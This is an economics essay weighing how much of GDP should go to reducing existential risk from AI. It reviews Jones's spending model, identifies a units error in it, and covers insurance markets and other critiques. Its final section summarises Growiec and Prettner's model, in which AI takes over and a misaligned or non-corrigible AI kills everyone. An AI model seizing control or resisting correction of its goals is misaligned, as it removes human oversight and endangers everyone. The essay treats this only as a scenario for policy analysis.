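Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven real dangers, not including AI: a deadly virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. With θ = 2, the seven separate premiums add up to 46% of consumption, but people would pay only 34% to be free of all seven. With θ = 4, the figures are 91% and 44%. All seven projects pass the usual test, but with θ = 2 society should prevent all the dangers except climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With θ = 4 it should prevent all except bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck call their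 inputs "speculative and largely illustrative", so these results are not recommendations.

An AI programme would have to compete with these other projects. If society had already paid to prevent the five disasters chosen at θ = 2, the rule would require any further project to have benefits of at least 1.45 times its cost. This would rule out a large programme whose benefits barely exceed its cost, but make little difference to a cheap and effective one. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion of AI measures would break even by removing about 1/700 of the risk, and would meet the stricter requirement by removing about 1/480.

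In Martin and Pindyck's analysis, other dangers make prevention more valuable because they leave survivors poorer, and poorer people value what they have left more highly. Thorstad argues that other dangers make prevention less valuable, since they could end humanity and cut short the future that prevention was meant to protect. Other dangers could affect the value of reducing AI risk in both ways, depending on whether they impoverish people or kill them.

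### Disasters that kill people

The 2020 paper extends the analysis to pandemics that kill people without making the survivors poorer. In the milder of two scenarios, a pandemic arrives every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of the population. With θ = 3, people would permanently give up about 10% of their consumption to eliminate this risk. If pandemics arrive twice as often, they would give up 18%. In both scenarios, more than a third of the premium exists only because people also face economic disasters. Martin and Pindyck based the 4% on the 1918 influenza, but that pandemic killed fewer than 1% of Americans, so these premiums are too high if future pandemics are no worse than that one.

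Martin and Pindyck find that Americans would pay between $0.5 trillion and $1.3 trillion a year, at 2018 levels of consumption, even if the VSL is only two or three times lifetime consumption. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's entire budget was then about $8 billion. Martin and Pindyck conclude that the country should spend far more on preventing pandemics, but they base that conclusion partly on separate studies showing that large reductions in the risk would be cheap.

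In their model, the premium depends only on each person's yearly risk of death, so a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 4% of people is exactly as bad as a 0.08% yearly chance that everyone dies. Taken literally, the same formula applies to AI. Ord's estimate of AI risk is roughly 0.1% a year. With θ = 3 and no other disasters, people would permanently give up about 7.7% of their consumption to eliminate a risk of that size.

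There are good reasons not to take it literally. Martin and Pindyck assume that the wealth of the dead passes to their children or to others, and the wage studies behind the VSL observed people who expected their families to outlive them. Neither condition holds if everyone dies. Martin and Pindyck also point out that adding up individual values produces impossible totals. Valued at seven times lifetime consumption, the lives of all Americans would be worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's GDP over the next 40 years.

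### What insurers sell

Companies can already buy insurance against some AI losses. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has covered AI systems that perform worse than promised. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began selling similar policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. These policies cover legal costs and damages when a faulty AI product leads to a claim.

Other insurers are trying to avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from some of their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. The largest AI companies also struggle to find enough cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million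 of cover for new kinds of AI risk, though one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. At $10 million per life, $300 million would compensate for 30 deaths.

The price of these policies is not a measure of what preventing an AI catastrophe is worth. A company buys liability insurance to protect its own assets, and it cannot lose more than it has, however many people its product harms. Insurers also rely on few customers making claims at once, but a worldwide disaster would hit every customer, along with the insurers' own investments.

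An insurance policy that paid out only if everyone died would be worthless to the buyer and would cost the insurer nothing, because nobody would be left to make or pay a claim. Its market price would be close to zero even if people would give up a large part of their income to prevent extinction. Pindyck and Wang note that insurance only moves resources from one party to another, whereas prevention changes what happens to the economy. Extinction would leave no resources to move, so prevention is the only protection worth buying.

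## Jones's model of the share of GDP to spend on AI risk

A disaster premium is the price of removing a danger completely. Nobody can offer complete protection from AI, so a budget also has to reflect how much risk each dollar removes. Jones built a small model that includes this, and concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the cases he considered. He circulated a first draft in January 2025 and a revised one in March, and published the final version later that year as a book chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). Jones changed the period of danger in the final abstract from "the next decade" to "the next decade or two", but kept his conclusions.

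### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones begins by comparing AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP as people cut back economic activity to avoid infection, and about 1.3 million Americans died. Jones puts the death rate at roughly 0.3%, although 1.3 million is closer to 0.4% of the population. Many experts think AI is at least this dangerous, so he suggests giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce AI risk could be worthwhile.

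Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to lose. Another problem with the comparison is that 0.3% is the share of people who died despite the precautions, while the value of the precautions depends on how many more would have died without them.

Lost output is also a poor measure of what people gave up for safety. Fernández-Villaverde and Jones (2020) compared deaths and economic losses across countries, US states and cities, and found every combination of high and low. Germany, Norway and South Korea had few deaths and small losses. New York City, Lombardy, Madrid and the United Kingdom had many deaths and large losses, which Fernández-Villaverde and Jones attribute to some mix of bad luck and bad policy.

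An earlier calculation gives a better idea of what avoiding the pandemic was worth. Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, asked how much of one year's consumption people would give up, at most, to avoid all the deaths. Their approximate answer is a product of three numbers:

share of a year's consumption ≈ death rate × value of a year of life × years lost per death

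They valued a year of life at six times a year's consumption and estimated that the average victim would otherwise have lived another 14.5 years. An early study from Imperial College London implied a death rate of 0.81% without precautions. Together these give 0.0081 × 6 × 14.5, or about 70% of a year's consumption. This is too high, because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. If risk aversion, θ, is 2, correcting for this turns a share a into a/(1 + a), which lowers 70% to 41%. With a death rate of 0.44%, which some later evidence supported, the corrected share is 28%.

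In the AI paper, Jones quotes this last result as 28% of GDP. It is 28% of consumption, or about 18% of GDP on the figures he uses. It is also a willingness to pay (WTP), so it doesn't show that the country should have spent that much. But it is several times the 4% that the country lost. Covid mostly killed older people, and its victims lost an average of 14.5 years of life. The average American would lose about 40 through extinction, so in this respect the Covid comparison understates the value of avoiding an AI catastrophe.

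In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the paper, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk but doubts that Covid is a good guide to how much it will pay. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But a country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone, whether or not they contributed. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari adds that the costs of fighting Covid were well defined, whereas it is less clear what investment in AI safety would consist of.

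### One choice and one risk

The model itself does not depend on the Covid figures. A typical person has an income, y, and divides it between consumption, c, and spending to reduce the risk of extinction, x. The danger comes only once, at the end of a period of T years. If people survive it, they go on to enjoy the rest of their lives, which have a total utility of V. The probability of extinction, δ, falls as x rises. The person chooses x to make the following sum as large as possible:

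u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c = y − x

Here u(c) is the utility of consumption during the period, and β discounts later utility. The model takes income as given, so spending on safety does not slow the economy or the development of AI.

At the best level of spending, giving up one more dollar of consumption costs as much utility as the extra safety provides:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left-hand side is the utility of one more dollar of consumption. On the right, −δ′(x) is how much that dollar would lower the risk if the person spent it on safety, and βV is the value of survival. The equation is the same rule that defines the optimal budget.

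Jones then rewrites the rule in terms of s, the share of income that goes to safety. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing them by u′(c) × c leaves x/c on the left, which equals s/(1 − s). On the right, he replaces −δ′(x) × x with the risk, δ, multiplied by its elasticity, η. The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The result is

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/(u′(c) × c)

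or, in words, elasticity × risk × value of life. The last factor expresses the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of consumption. Jones divides $10 million by average US consumption of $56,000 a year, which gives about 180. He measures x over the whole T-year period but the value of life against a single year's consumption, and this mismatch in units affects all the results below.

For a first estimate, Jones uses an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180:

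s/(1 − s) = 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

This makes s about 1.8% of GDP. An elasticity of 0.01 means that raising safety spending by 1% would cut a 1% risk to 0.9999%. Jones considers it plausible that spending would achieve at least this much, but he doesn't derive the figure from evidence. In slides from July 2025, he reached the same 1.8% with an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%, so the individual inputs are best read as illustrations. Jones wrote in the January draft that spending at least 1.8% was "likely optimal", but by March he wrote only that it "could be optimal".

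### How spending lowers the risk

The first estimate treats the elasticity and the risk as fixed, although both change as spending rises. To solve the model properly, Jones needs to specify how the risk responds to spending. He assumes that

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and N is the number of people, so that Nx is total spending. The mitigable share, φ, is the part of the risk that unlimited money could remove. The first term is therefore the risk that will remain whatever anyone spends. The second term shrinks towards zero as spending grows, at a speed set by α.

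Since α is hard to interpret, Jones sets it using ξ, the fraction of the mitigable risk that would disappear if society spent one full year's GDP on safety. Then αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ), or about 6.9 at his baseline values.

At baseline, the risk with no spending is 1%, and φ and ξ are both 0.5. Spending can then remove at most half of the risk, so the total cannot fall below 0.5%. A year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total to 0.75%, and a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%. American GDP is about $31 trillion a year, and the first 1% of that, $310 billion, would lower the risk only from 1% to about 0.997%. These values therefore do not assume that safety spending is cheap and effective.

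| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Mitigable share, φ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Effectiveness of spending, ξ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of remaining life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Risk aversion, θ | 2 | fixed |
| Value of each year relative to the one before | 0.99 | fixed |
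| Value placed on future generations | none | fixed |

Jones adjusts the value of life for the delay before the danger arrives. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left after ten years, so Jones reduces the value of life from $10 million to $7.5 million. After discounting, this is worth about 120 times a year's consumption. The baseline leaves out the possibility that AI will make people richer or help them live longer, which would make survival more valuable. Jones includes some of these benefits in the $15 million value of life at the top of the simulated range.

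### The best share of GDP

Combining the risk function with the rule for the best level of spending gives the condition that Jones solves, referred to from here on as the printed formula:

e^(αNx) = αN × φδ₀ × βV/u′(c)

The left-hand side rises with spending. The right-hand side falls, because people who spend more on safety have less to consume and value each remaining dollar more. With θ = 2 and income set to 1, dividing by u′(c) is the same as multiplying by (1 − x)². At baseline, the formula becomes

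e^(6.93x) = 6.93 × 0.005 × 122 × (1 − x)²

Both sides equal about 3 when x is 0.158, so the best share is 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years.

Jones also gives an approximation that is easier to follow:

s ≈ WTP − 1/(ξT)

The WTP in this formula is for removing the mitigable part of the risk. At baseline it is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 60% of a year's GDP. Subtracting the second term, 1/(0.5 × 10) or 20%, leaves 40%. Jones points out that the approximation breaks down when spending is this large. It is more accurate for a risk of 0.5%, where it gives 10% and the full solution gives 8.3%.

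He then changes one input at a time:

| Case | Best share of GDP | Risk that remains | Part of the mitigable risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% | 67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 44% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 80% |
| φ = 0.2 | 5.9% | 0.93% | 33% |
| φ = 0.8 | 20.8% | 0.39% | 76% |
| ξ = 0.2 | 7.2% | 0.93% | 15% |
| ξ = 0.8 | 12.5% | 0.57% | 87% |
| Value of life $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% | 44% |
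| Value of life $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% | 75% |
| T = 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% | 44% |
| T = 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% | 76% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% | 87% |

Halving the risk has the same effect on the budget as halving the value of life, because the formula multiplies the two. The best share is low when spending does little to reduce the risk, but it also falls when spending is so effective that a smaller sum is enough. This is why the best share is lower at ξ = 0.8 than at baseline, even though each dollar achieves more. If the danger is 20 years away, people can spread the work over a longer period, and the yearly share falls to 10.2%.

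In the last case, Jones adds one future generation as large as the present population. He values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of an average American, because they would be newborns rather than 40-year-olds. This nearly doubles the budget, though Jones calls it a "quite limited degree of altruism".

The best share in every row is well above the 1.8% from the first estimate, mainly because the elasticity is higher. The full model calculates the elasticity instead of assuming it, and the baseline value is 0.275, more than 27 times the 0.01 used in the first estimate. The risk and the value of life are both lower than in the first estimate. Putting the baseline outcomes into the three-factor formula gives 0.275 × 0.0067 × 103, or about 0.19, which corresponds to the 15.8% share. The elasticity is at least 0.058 in every row, so the table's results don't apply if 0.01 is realistic.

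### When the best budget is zero

Spending nothing is best if even the first dollar would do more good as ordinary consumption. Jones gives an approximate condition for this:

ξT × WTP < 1

At baseline, the left-hand side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which is above 1. If either φ or ξ were five times smaller, it would be 0.6, and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

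The exact formula gives a best budget of zero if the risk is below about 0.24%, φ is below about 0.12, or ξ is below about 0.15, with the other inputs at baseline. One very low value is enough to rule out spending because the condition multiplies the inputs, though Jones describes the cases with little or no spending as combining a low risk with ineffective mitigation.

Moderately pessimistic values can also bring the best share to zero when combined. Jones reports that the best share exceeds 5% in every row of his table, including those where φ or ξ is 0.2. But if both are 0.2, the printed formula gives a budget of zero.

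Small changes in the risk greatly change the model's optimal spending near the cut-off. Optimal spending is zero at a risk of 0.2%, about 2.7% of GDP at 0.3%, and 8.3% at 0.5%. Jones describes 0.5% as roughly the Covid level, but at the 0.3% he uses in his opening comparison, optimal spending is less than the 4% of GDP that the country lost.

### Ten million simulations

Nobody knows the right values for most of these inputs, so Jones solved the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from the ranges given earlier. Every value within a range was equally likely. He ran two more versions, one that counts a future generation and one that allows the risk to be as high as 10%.

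| | Main version | One future generation counts | Risk between 0 and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs in which the best share is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Runs in which it is at least 1% | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

In the main version of the model, the optimal budget is nearly always either zero or very large. Fewer than 2% of runs give a budget above zero but below 1% of GDP. The average is 8.1% of GDP across all runs and about 12% across the runs with some spending.

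The percentages depend heavily on the ranges Jones chose. His ranges for the risk, φ, ξ and the value of life are all centred on or very near the baseline values, so most runs have inputs that favour spending. The mitigable share is above one half in half of all runs, and spending a year's GDP removes at least a tenth of the mitigable risk in about nine runs in ten.

The range for the risk matters in a similar way. If every value between 0 and 2% is equally likely, nine-tenths of the draws are above 0.2%, and only one in 200 is below 0.01%. Someone unsure of the order of magnitude might give equal weight to 0.002–0.02%, 0.02–0.2% and 0.2–2%. Two-thirds of their draws would then be below 0.2%, where the best budget is zero if the other inputs are at baseline. But the main version also excludes risks above 2%, though many AI researchers give higher figures.

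For these reasons, the 65.1% is the share of assumed input combinations for which the formula gives a best budget of at least 1% of GDP, not the probability that spending that much is right. The 8.1% also may not be the best budget for a government that shares Jones's uncertainty, because each run finds the best budget for someone who knows all the inputs, while a real government has to choose one budget without knowing them.

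### From the model to a budget

In a later interview article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports that Jones's modelling suggests spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. That is stronger than the paper's claim, since the best amount to spend is zero in a third of its simulations. Jones told Gilson that he could not give an exact figure, but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

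In slides from August 2025, Jones called it "straightforward" to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. He gives no separate calculation for that figure, which is smaller than almost every positive budget in his simulations. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones repeats the figure and warns that the simple argument from the value of life is incomplete because it ignores how effective the spending would be.

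The model also doesn't specify who would pay. In it, one typical person decides for everyone, whereas AI companies compete. Jones told Gilson that each company may think the race will go on without it and that it is safer than its rivals, which gives it a reason to keep racing. He suggests taxing the specialised chips that train AI systems and spending the revenue on safety research.

Chevalier assumes that national governments would do the spending, and looks at what they have paid to prevent a comparable disaster, an asteroid strike. Chevalier estimates that American efforts since 2015 have halved the chance of an asteroid devastating the country. This lowers the risk over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000, preventing about 4,100 expected deaths in a population of 340 million. If the programme cost $3 billion, a deliberately high figure, the government paid about $0.75 million per expected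 death prevented, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses.

The calculation is rough because Chevalier guessed that the programme halved the risk. It also measures what the government was willing to spend, which may be less than the protection was worth. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Europe spends about half as much per person on it as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing, although an asteroid could hit any of them.

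Chevalier expects AI to be a harder case. Other countries could leave the United States to pay for safety research, as they do with asteroids. And if the United States placed costly limits on its own AI development, other countries might respond by taking more risks, especially poorer ones with more to gain from rapid growth.

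## Checking and extending Jones's estimate

Safety spending should cost less than the risk reduction is worth. Jones doesn't compare the two, but his published numbers allow it. His model treats income and consumption as equal, so annual income is $56,000 per person. Spending 15.8% of that each year for ten years costs about $88,000 per person. It lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. People would therefore pay more than two and a half times what the risk reduction is worth to them.

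This comparison overstates the case for the programme. If income is measured as actual GDP per person ($90,012), the cost is about $142,000. After adjusting for the ten-year delay, Jones values a life at about $6.8 million, which cuts the benefit to roughly $23,000.

On these inputs the best budget is zero, because even the first dollars, which do the most good in this model, cost more than they are worth. At the starting rate, spending a year's income of $56,000 would remove about 0.35 percentage points of risk, worth about $35,000 at $10 million per life. The first dollars therefore prevent American deaths at a cost of about $16 million each.

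Jones's own estimate of willingness to pay (WTP) supports the same conclusion. He calculates that people would give up at most 60% of one year's income to remove all of the mitigable risk. Yet his optimal budget costs 158% of a year's income over the decade and removes only two-thirds of that risk.

### Where the mismatch comes from

Jones counts spending and the value of life in different units. In a footnote on the effectiveness of spending, he writes that one year's GDP is x = 1/T, because a period lasts T years. So x = 1 means spending all of GDP for the whole period, which is ten years at baseline. But he sets the value of life at 180, which is $10 million divided by one year's consumption. In ten-year units it should be 18. The printed formula is therefore equivalent to valuing a life at $100 million, or $200 million if the danger is 20 years away.

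To correct this, go back to Jones's rule for the best level of spending, u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV. If people give up a share x of their income in every year of the period, they lose consumption in T years, not one:

T × u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Putting in Jones's risk function gives the rescaled formula, which is the printed formula with the value of life divided by T:

e^(αNx) = αN × φδ₀ × βV/(T × u′(c))

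At baseline, this becomes

e^(6.93x) = 0.42 × (1 − x)²

With no spending, the left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is 0.42, so the first dollar buys 42 cents' worth of safety. It would buy 62 cents' worth at the full $10 million, without the adjustment for delay. The gap between the two sides widens as spending rises, so the best share to spend is zero.

In the August 2025 slides, Jones describes spending as a "one-time investment", which might suggest measuring everything against a single year instead. If we do, a year's GDP is x = 1 and αN has to be ten times smaller, but the first dollar still buys 42 cents' worth of safety.

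These calculations use the March 2025 draft. The final chapter probably has the same mismatch, because correcting it would have changed the headline results, which appear to be the same. Jones still says in the final abstract that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases, and in January 2026 Gilson reported the same average of just over 8% and the same one-third of simulations with no spending.

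### The budget with consistent units

At baseline, the rescaled formula gives the same answer as the printed one does for a risk ten times smaller:

| Extinction risk with no spending | Best share of GDP, printed formula | Best share of GDP, rescaled formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 3% | 27.4% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 46.2% | 23.2% |

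Spending is not worthwhile in Jones's baseline, but it becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%, or about 1.6% if a life is worth the full $10 million despite the delay. At a risk of 5%, for example, ten years of spending cost about $46,000 per person, and the resulting reduction in risk is worth about $75,000, even with the lower value of life.

Most of Jones's other results no longer hold. Of the 12 cases in his table, 11 now give a best budget of zero. One of these, in which spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the mitigable risk, only just falls short, because the first dollar buys 98 cents' worth of safety. If the inputs vary over the ranges he used in his main simulations, about 85% of combinations give zero, compared with 33.1% in his version. If the risk can be as high as 10%, about half give zero, compared with 12.8% in his version.

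The model can still support very large budgets. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. With Jones's other inputs, those figures would justify spending 8% to 16% of GDP a year. But Jones told Gilson that even a 1% risk would justify economically large measures, and his baseline doesn't support that claim.

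### What could justify spending at a 1% risk

The rescaled formula gives zero at a 1% risk partly because, in the risk function Jones chose, the first billion dollars reduces risk only slightly more than the hundredth does. Real programmes may not work like this, since researchers can do the cheapest and most useful work first.

Jones's simpler estimate of 1.8% of GDP allows for such early gains. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who discussed the paper at a conference, rewrites that estimate in dollars:

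spending per person ≈ elasticity × $100,000

With Jones's elasticity of 0.01, this is $1,000 per person over the whole period. If the period is ten years, that is $100 per person a year, or about 0.18% of consumption. The total for 340 million Americans is $34 billion a year. Lashkari questions the 0.01 figure.

A constant elasticity makes early spending very productive. Suppose the country raises its total safety spending over the decade from $10 billion to $20 billion. With an elasticity of 0.01, this lowers a 1% risk to about 0.993%, preventing about 23,500 expected American deaths worth $235 billion. Under Jones's baseline risk function, the same extra $10 billion prevents about 600 deaths worth $6 billion. The extra spending is therefore worthwhile under a constant elasticity but not under Jones's baseline, and Jones gives no evidence for either assumption.

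Both assumptions also rule out the possibility that spending makes things worse. A reader of the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (three orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold) feared that spending $100 billion a year could do more harm than spending nothing. Many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of having increased it. If the reader is right, the budget would have to grow slowly enough for funders to tell good projects from harmful ones.

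A higher value of life after AI would also strengthen the case for spending, but at baseline it would have to rise from $10 million to about $24 million before the first dollar was worth spending. In Jones's model, greater wealth alone can't raise it that much, because utility has an upper limit when risk aversion, θ, is 2. Even infinite consumption would raise the value of survival by only about a fifth, so AI would also have to at least double the number of years people have left.

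A θ of 2 may be too high for this purpose. Lashkari cites estimates that the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises by 0.5% to 1% when income rises by 1%, which implies a θ of only about 0.3 to 0.8. Utility then has no upper limit, and greater wealth could justify some spending at a 1% risk. But if θ is 0.5, consumption would have to rise roughly twentyfold first.

Counting more people is a more direct way to reach a positive budget. If Americans also valued a future generation as much as Jones assumes in his altruistic case, the rescaled formula would give about 4.9% of GDP. Jones describes that case as tripling the value of survival, but his published result of 29.5% requires a factor of nearly 3.7. An exact tripling would lower the rescaled result to 2.7%.

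Including people in other countries has a similar effect. The world's total willingness to pay is six or seven times America's, so if other countries shared the cost, the first dollar would buy $2.50 to $3 worth of safety instead of 42 cents' worth. This assumes that each dollar removes as much risk as in Jones's baseline.

### Lashkari's objections

Lashkari calls the paper "admirably bold" and urges economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data. But he questions nearly every part of the set-up, starting with the estimate of the risk. Survey answers may be distorted by overconfidence, the wording of the questions, and people's tendency to overstate small probabilities. If researchers whose evidence supports a 1% risk report 5% instead, the best share of GDP to spend under the rescaled formula rises from zero to 8.3%.

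He also quotes two critics of the survey that Jones cites. Weiss-Blatt, a writer and researcher, calls its organisers' work a "well-funded panic campaign". Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, complains that the survey asks how much to worry instead of analysing the risks carefully. Weiss-Blatt's charge is about motives and doesn't show that the answers are wrong. Dietterich's is more useful for setting a budget, because a government can't work out from a single overall probability which dangers it could reduce.

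Safety spending is also hard to separate from AI development, though Jones's model treats the two as unrelated. Lashkari points out that most of the risk-reduction proposals in a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would also affect AI development. A rule that delays a dangerous system might need little public money but cost a great deal in lost output, while some safety research might make AI products more useful and partly pay for itself. Lashkari put all US investment in AI at about 1% of GDP. Jones's baseline safety budget would have been nearly 16 times that, and it is hard to see what the money would have bought.

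Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison. Its probabilities are easier to estimate and its disasters more concrete, yet he says the United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2%, apparently of GDP, on preventing it. Like the asteroid comparison, this shows what governments are willing to spend, not what they should spend.

He also asks about catastrophes in which nobody dies. AI could cause mass unemployment, concentrate economic and political power in a few hands, or deprive people of the fulfilment they get from work. The VSL doesn't measure the harm from these outcomes, so a budget based on it leaves them out.

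Even for extinction, it may be wrong to add up the values of individual lives. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual, and Chevalier notes that Jones has to assume it is. Someone who cares about the survival of humanity or its culture would want to spend more than this sum implies. But Chevalier also mentions that the public may see extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths.

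Jones averages over uncertain outcomes, but people may dislike not knowing the probabilities. Lashkari sets out a common way to model this dislike, in which society chooses the policy that does best under the worst plausible assumptions. If only the size of the risk is in doubt, this rule favors caution. With plausible risks between 0.1% and 5%, society would act as if the risk were 5%. But if it is also plausible that money can't reduce the risk at all, the worst case is a 5% risk that nobody can lower, and society would spend nothing.

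Finally, in Jones's model society chooses its spending only once, whereas a government could revise its budget as it learns. Lashkari sketches a version in which society chooses its safety spending and its use of AI again in each period. Being able to revise spending could justify an early programme whose direct benefits are less than its cost, because the results would help the government decide whether to expand it. Lashkari doesn't estimate how large such a programme should be.

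### Inferring altruism from foreign aid

Jones's main results rest on the assumption that people care only about themselves. A 2026 extension of his model adds concern for strangers and uses foreign aid to measure it. People in the extended model divide their income between their own consumption, aid that saves lives abroad today, and AI safety. A country that gives life-saving aid is giving up some consumption to save people it has no ties to. Preventing extinction would protect all eight billion people, so a consistent country should value strangers' lives as much when it sets its AI safety budget as when it gives aid.

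The extension counts only the part of foreign aid that saves lives, because much aid has other purposes. It also leaves out private donations, most of which don't aim to save lives. In the extension, this modest altruism raises the best budget from Jones's 1.8% of GDP to 4%. Its author thinks even 4% is too low, because aid budgets understate how much people care about others.

The extension starts from Jones's 1.8%, so it has the same problem with units. Spread over ten years, the selfish budget is about 0.18% of GDP a year. If altruism raises that in the same proportion as before, the budget becomes about 0.4% a year, rather than 4%.

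The size of the increase is also doubtful. To raise the budget from 1.8% to 4%, concern for foreigners would have to make survival about 2.3 times as valuable. The lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion at $10 million each, so the country would have to value each foreign life at about $580,000. Aid budgets may imply much less. If a government funds aid until spending more would no longer be worthwhile, it values a foreign life at what it costs to save one more. The best charities save a life for about $5,000, according to a comment on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*. At that value, counting all foreigners would raise the value of survival by only about 1%. Government aid is probably less efficient than the best charities, but it would have to cost more than 100 times as much per life saved to imply a value of $580,000.

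The commenter sees strong reasons to invest in AI safety but doubts Jones's cost-benefit argument for it, because by the same logic the money could save far more lives through global health programmes. The extension's author replies that the two figures can't be compared directly, since $10 million is what people will pay for their own safety and $5,000 is what it costs to save someone else. A government deciding how much its citizens should give up for their own protection can reasonably use the $10 million figure.

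Under the extension, someone who has already decided to give money away should fund whatever saves the most lives per dollar. If we count the whole world's population, the first dollars spent in Jones's baseline save lives at about $690,000 each. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.01, raising spending from $10 billion to $20 billion saves lives at about $18,000 each. Both figures are higher than the cost per life saved at the best global health charities, though neither includes future generations.

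## What a social planner would give up to avoid AI extinction

Jones's main results count only people alive today and leave out most of the wealth that AI might create. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, include that wealth and all future years. They imagine a social planner, an idealised decision-maker who wants to maximise human well-being over all future time. The planner faces transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.

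In Growiec and Prettner's model, an AI takeover can lead to either rapid growth or human extinction. They argue that growth can explode only if AI makes the important decisions, because waiting for humans would slow everything down. If the AI's goals match human interests and continue to do so, consumption might grow by 30% a year, an outcome they call "cornucopia". If the goals are wrong from the start, everyone dies immediately. If the goals are right at first but become harmful as circumstances change, and the AI is "non-corrigible", meaning it cannot correct them, everyone dies later.

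Suppose that nobody can stop the takeover, but the planner can swap the risky takeover for a safe one by giving up a share of consumption every year forever. The largest share the planner would give up measures how much the swap is worth. Economists call this kind of measure an equivalent variation, which is the change in consumption that would be as good or bad as some other change. The paper defines the equivalent variation as the share of consumption that people keep, so the planner gives up the rest.

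### The formula

Growiec and Prettner calculate these payments with risk aversion, θ, set at 1, so the utility of a year is ln C, the natural logarithm of consumption. They measure C as a multiple of the consumption level at which life has no value, so a person at that level has a utility of ln 1 = 0, the same as someone who is dead.

The payment for removing an immediate risk of extinction follows in five steps:

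1. After a safe takeover, consumption starts at C₀ and grows at a rate g. Utility after t years is ln C₀ + gt.
2. Discounting each year at a rate ρ (rho) and adding up all future years gives total welfare, W = (ln C₀ + g/ρ)/ρ.
3. If everyone might die at once with probability p, expected welfare falls by pW.
4. If people instead keep only a share k of their consumption, utility changes by ln k every year. This is a negative number, and over all future years it adds up to ln k/ρ.
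5. The planner is indifferent when the two losses are equal, so ln k/ρ = −pW.

The share kept is therefore

k = exp(−p(ln C₀ + g/ρ))

With a 10% risk, 30% growth and 3% discounting, the paper's table gives k as 0.125, which is a payment of 87.5%. The paper doesn't give a value for C₀, but it can be calculated from this entry. The logarithm of the unrounded entry, 0.125457, is −2.076. Dividing by −0.1 gives 20.76, and subtracting g/ρ, which is 10, leaves a ln C₀ of about 10.76. The same value reproduces the other entries. With 5% growth and 0.2% discounting, for example, the formula gives exp(−0.1 × 35.76), or 2.8%, which matches the table. The paper's printed equation compares a risky takeover with no takeover, but the table's numbers fit a comparison with a safe takeover, which is also what the text describes.

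A payment of 87.5% is less extreme than it sounds because consumption in this world grows by 30% a year. People start with an eighth of what they had and are as rich as before within seven years. With ordinary growth of 1.75% a year, the same formula gives a payment of 68%, and people would need well over half a century to recover.

### Payments for large and small risks

With 30% growth and 3% discounting, the planner would pay the following shares of consumption every year:

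| Danger removed | Payment |
|---|---|
| Certain extinction 100 years after takeover | 92% |
| 10% risk of immediate extinction | 87.5% |
| 10% immediate risk, then a 10% risk 50 years later | 93.9% |
| 1% immediate risk, then a 1% risk 50 years later | 24.9% |
| A continuous risk that rises as people consume more | more than 99.9% |
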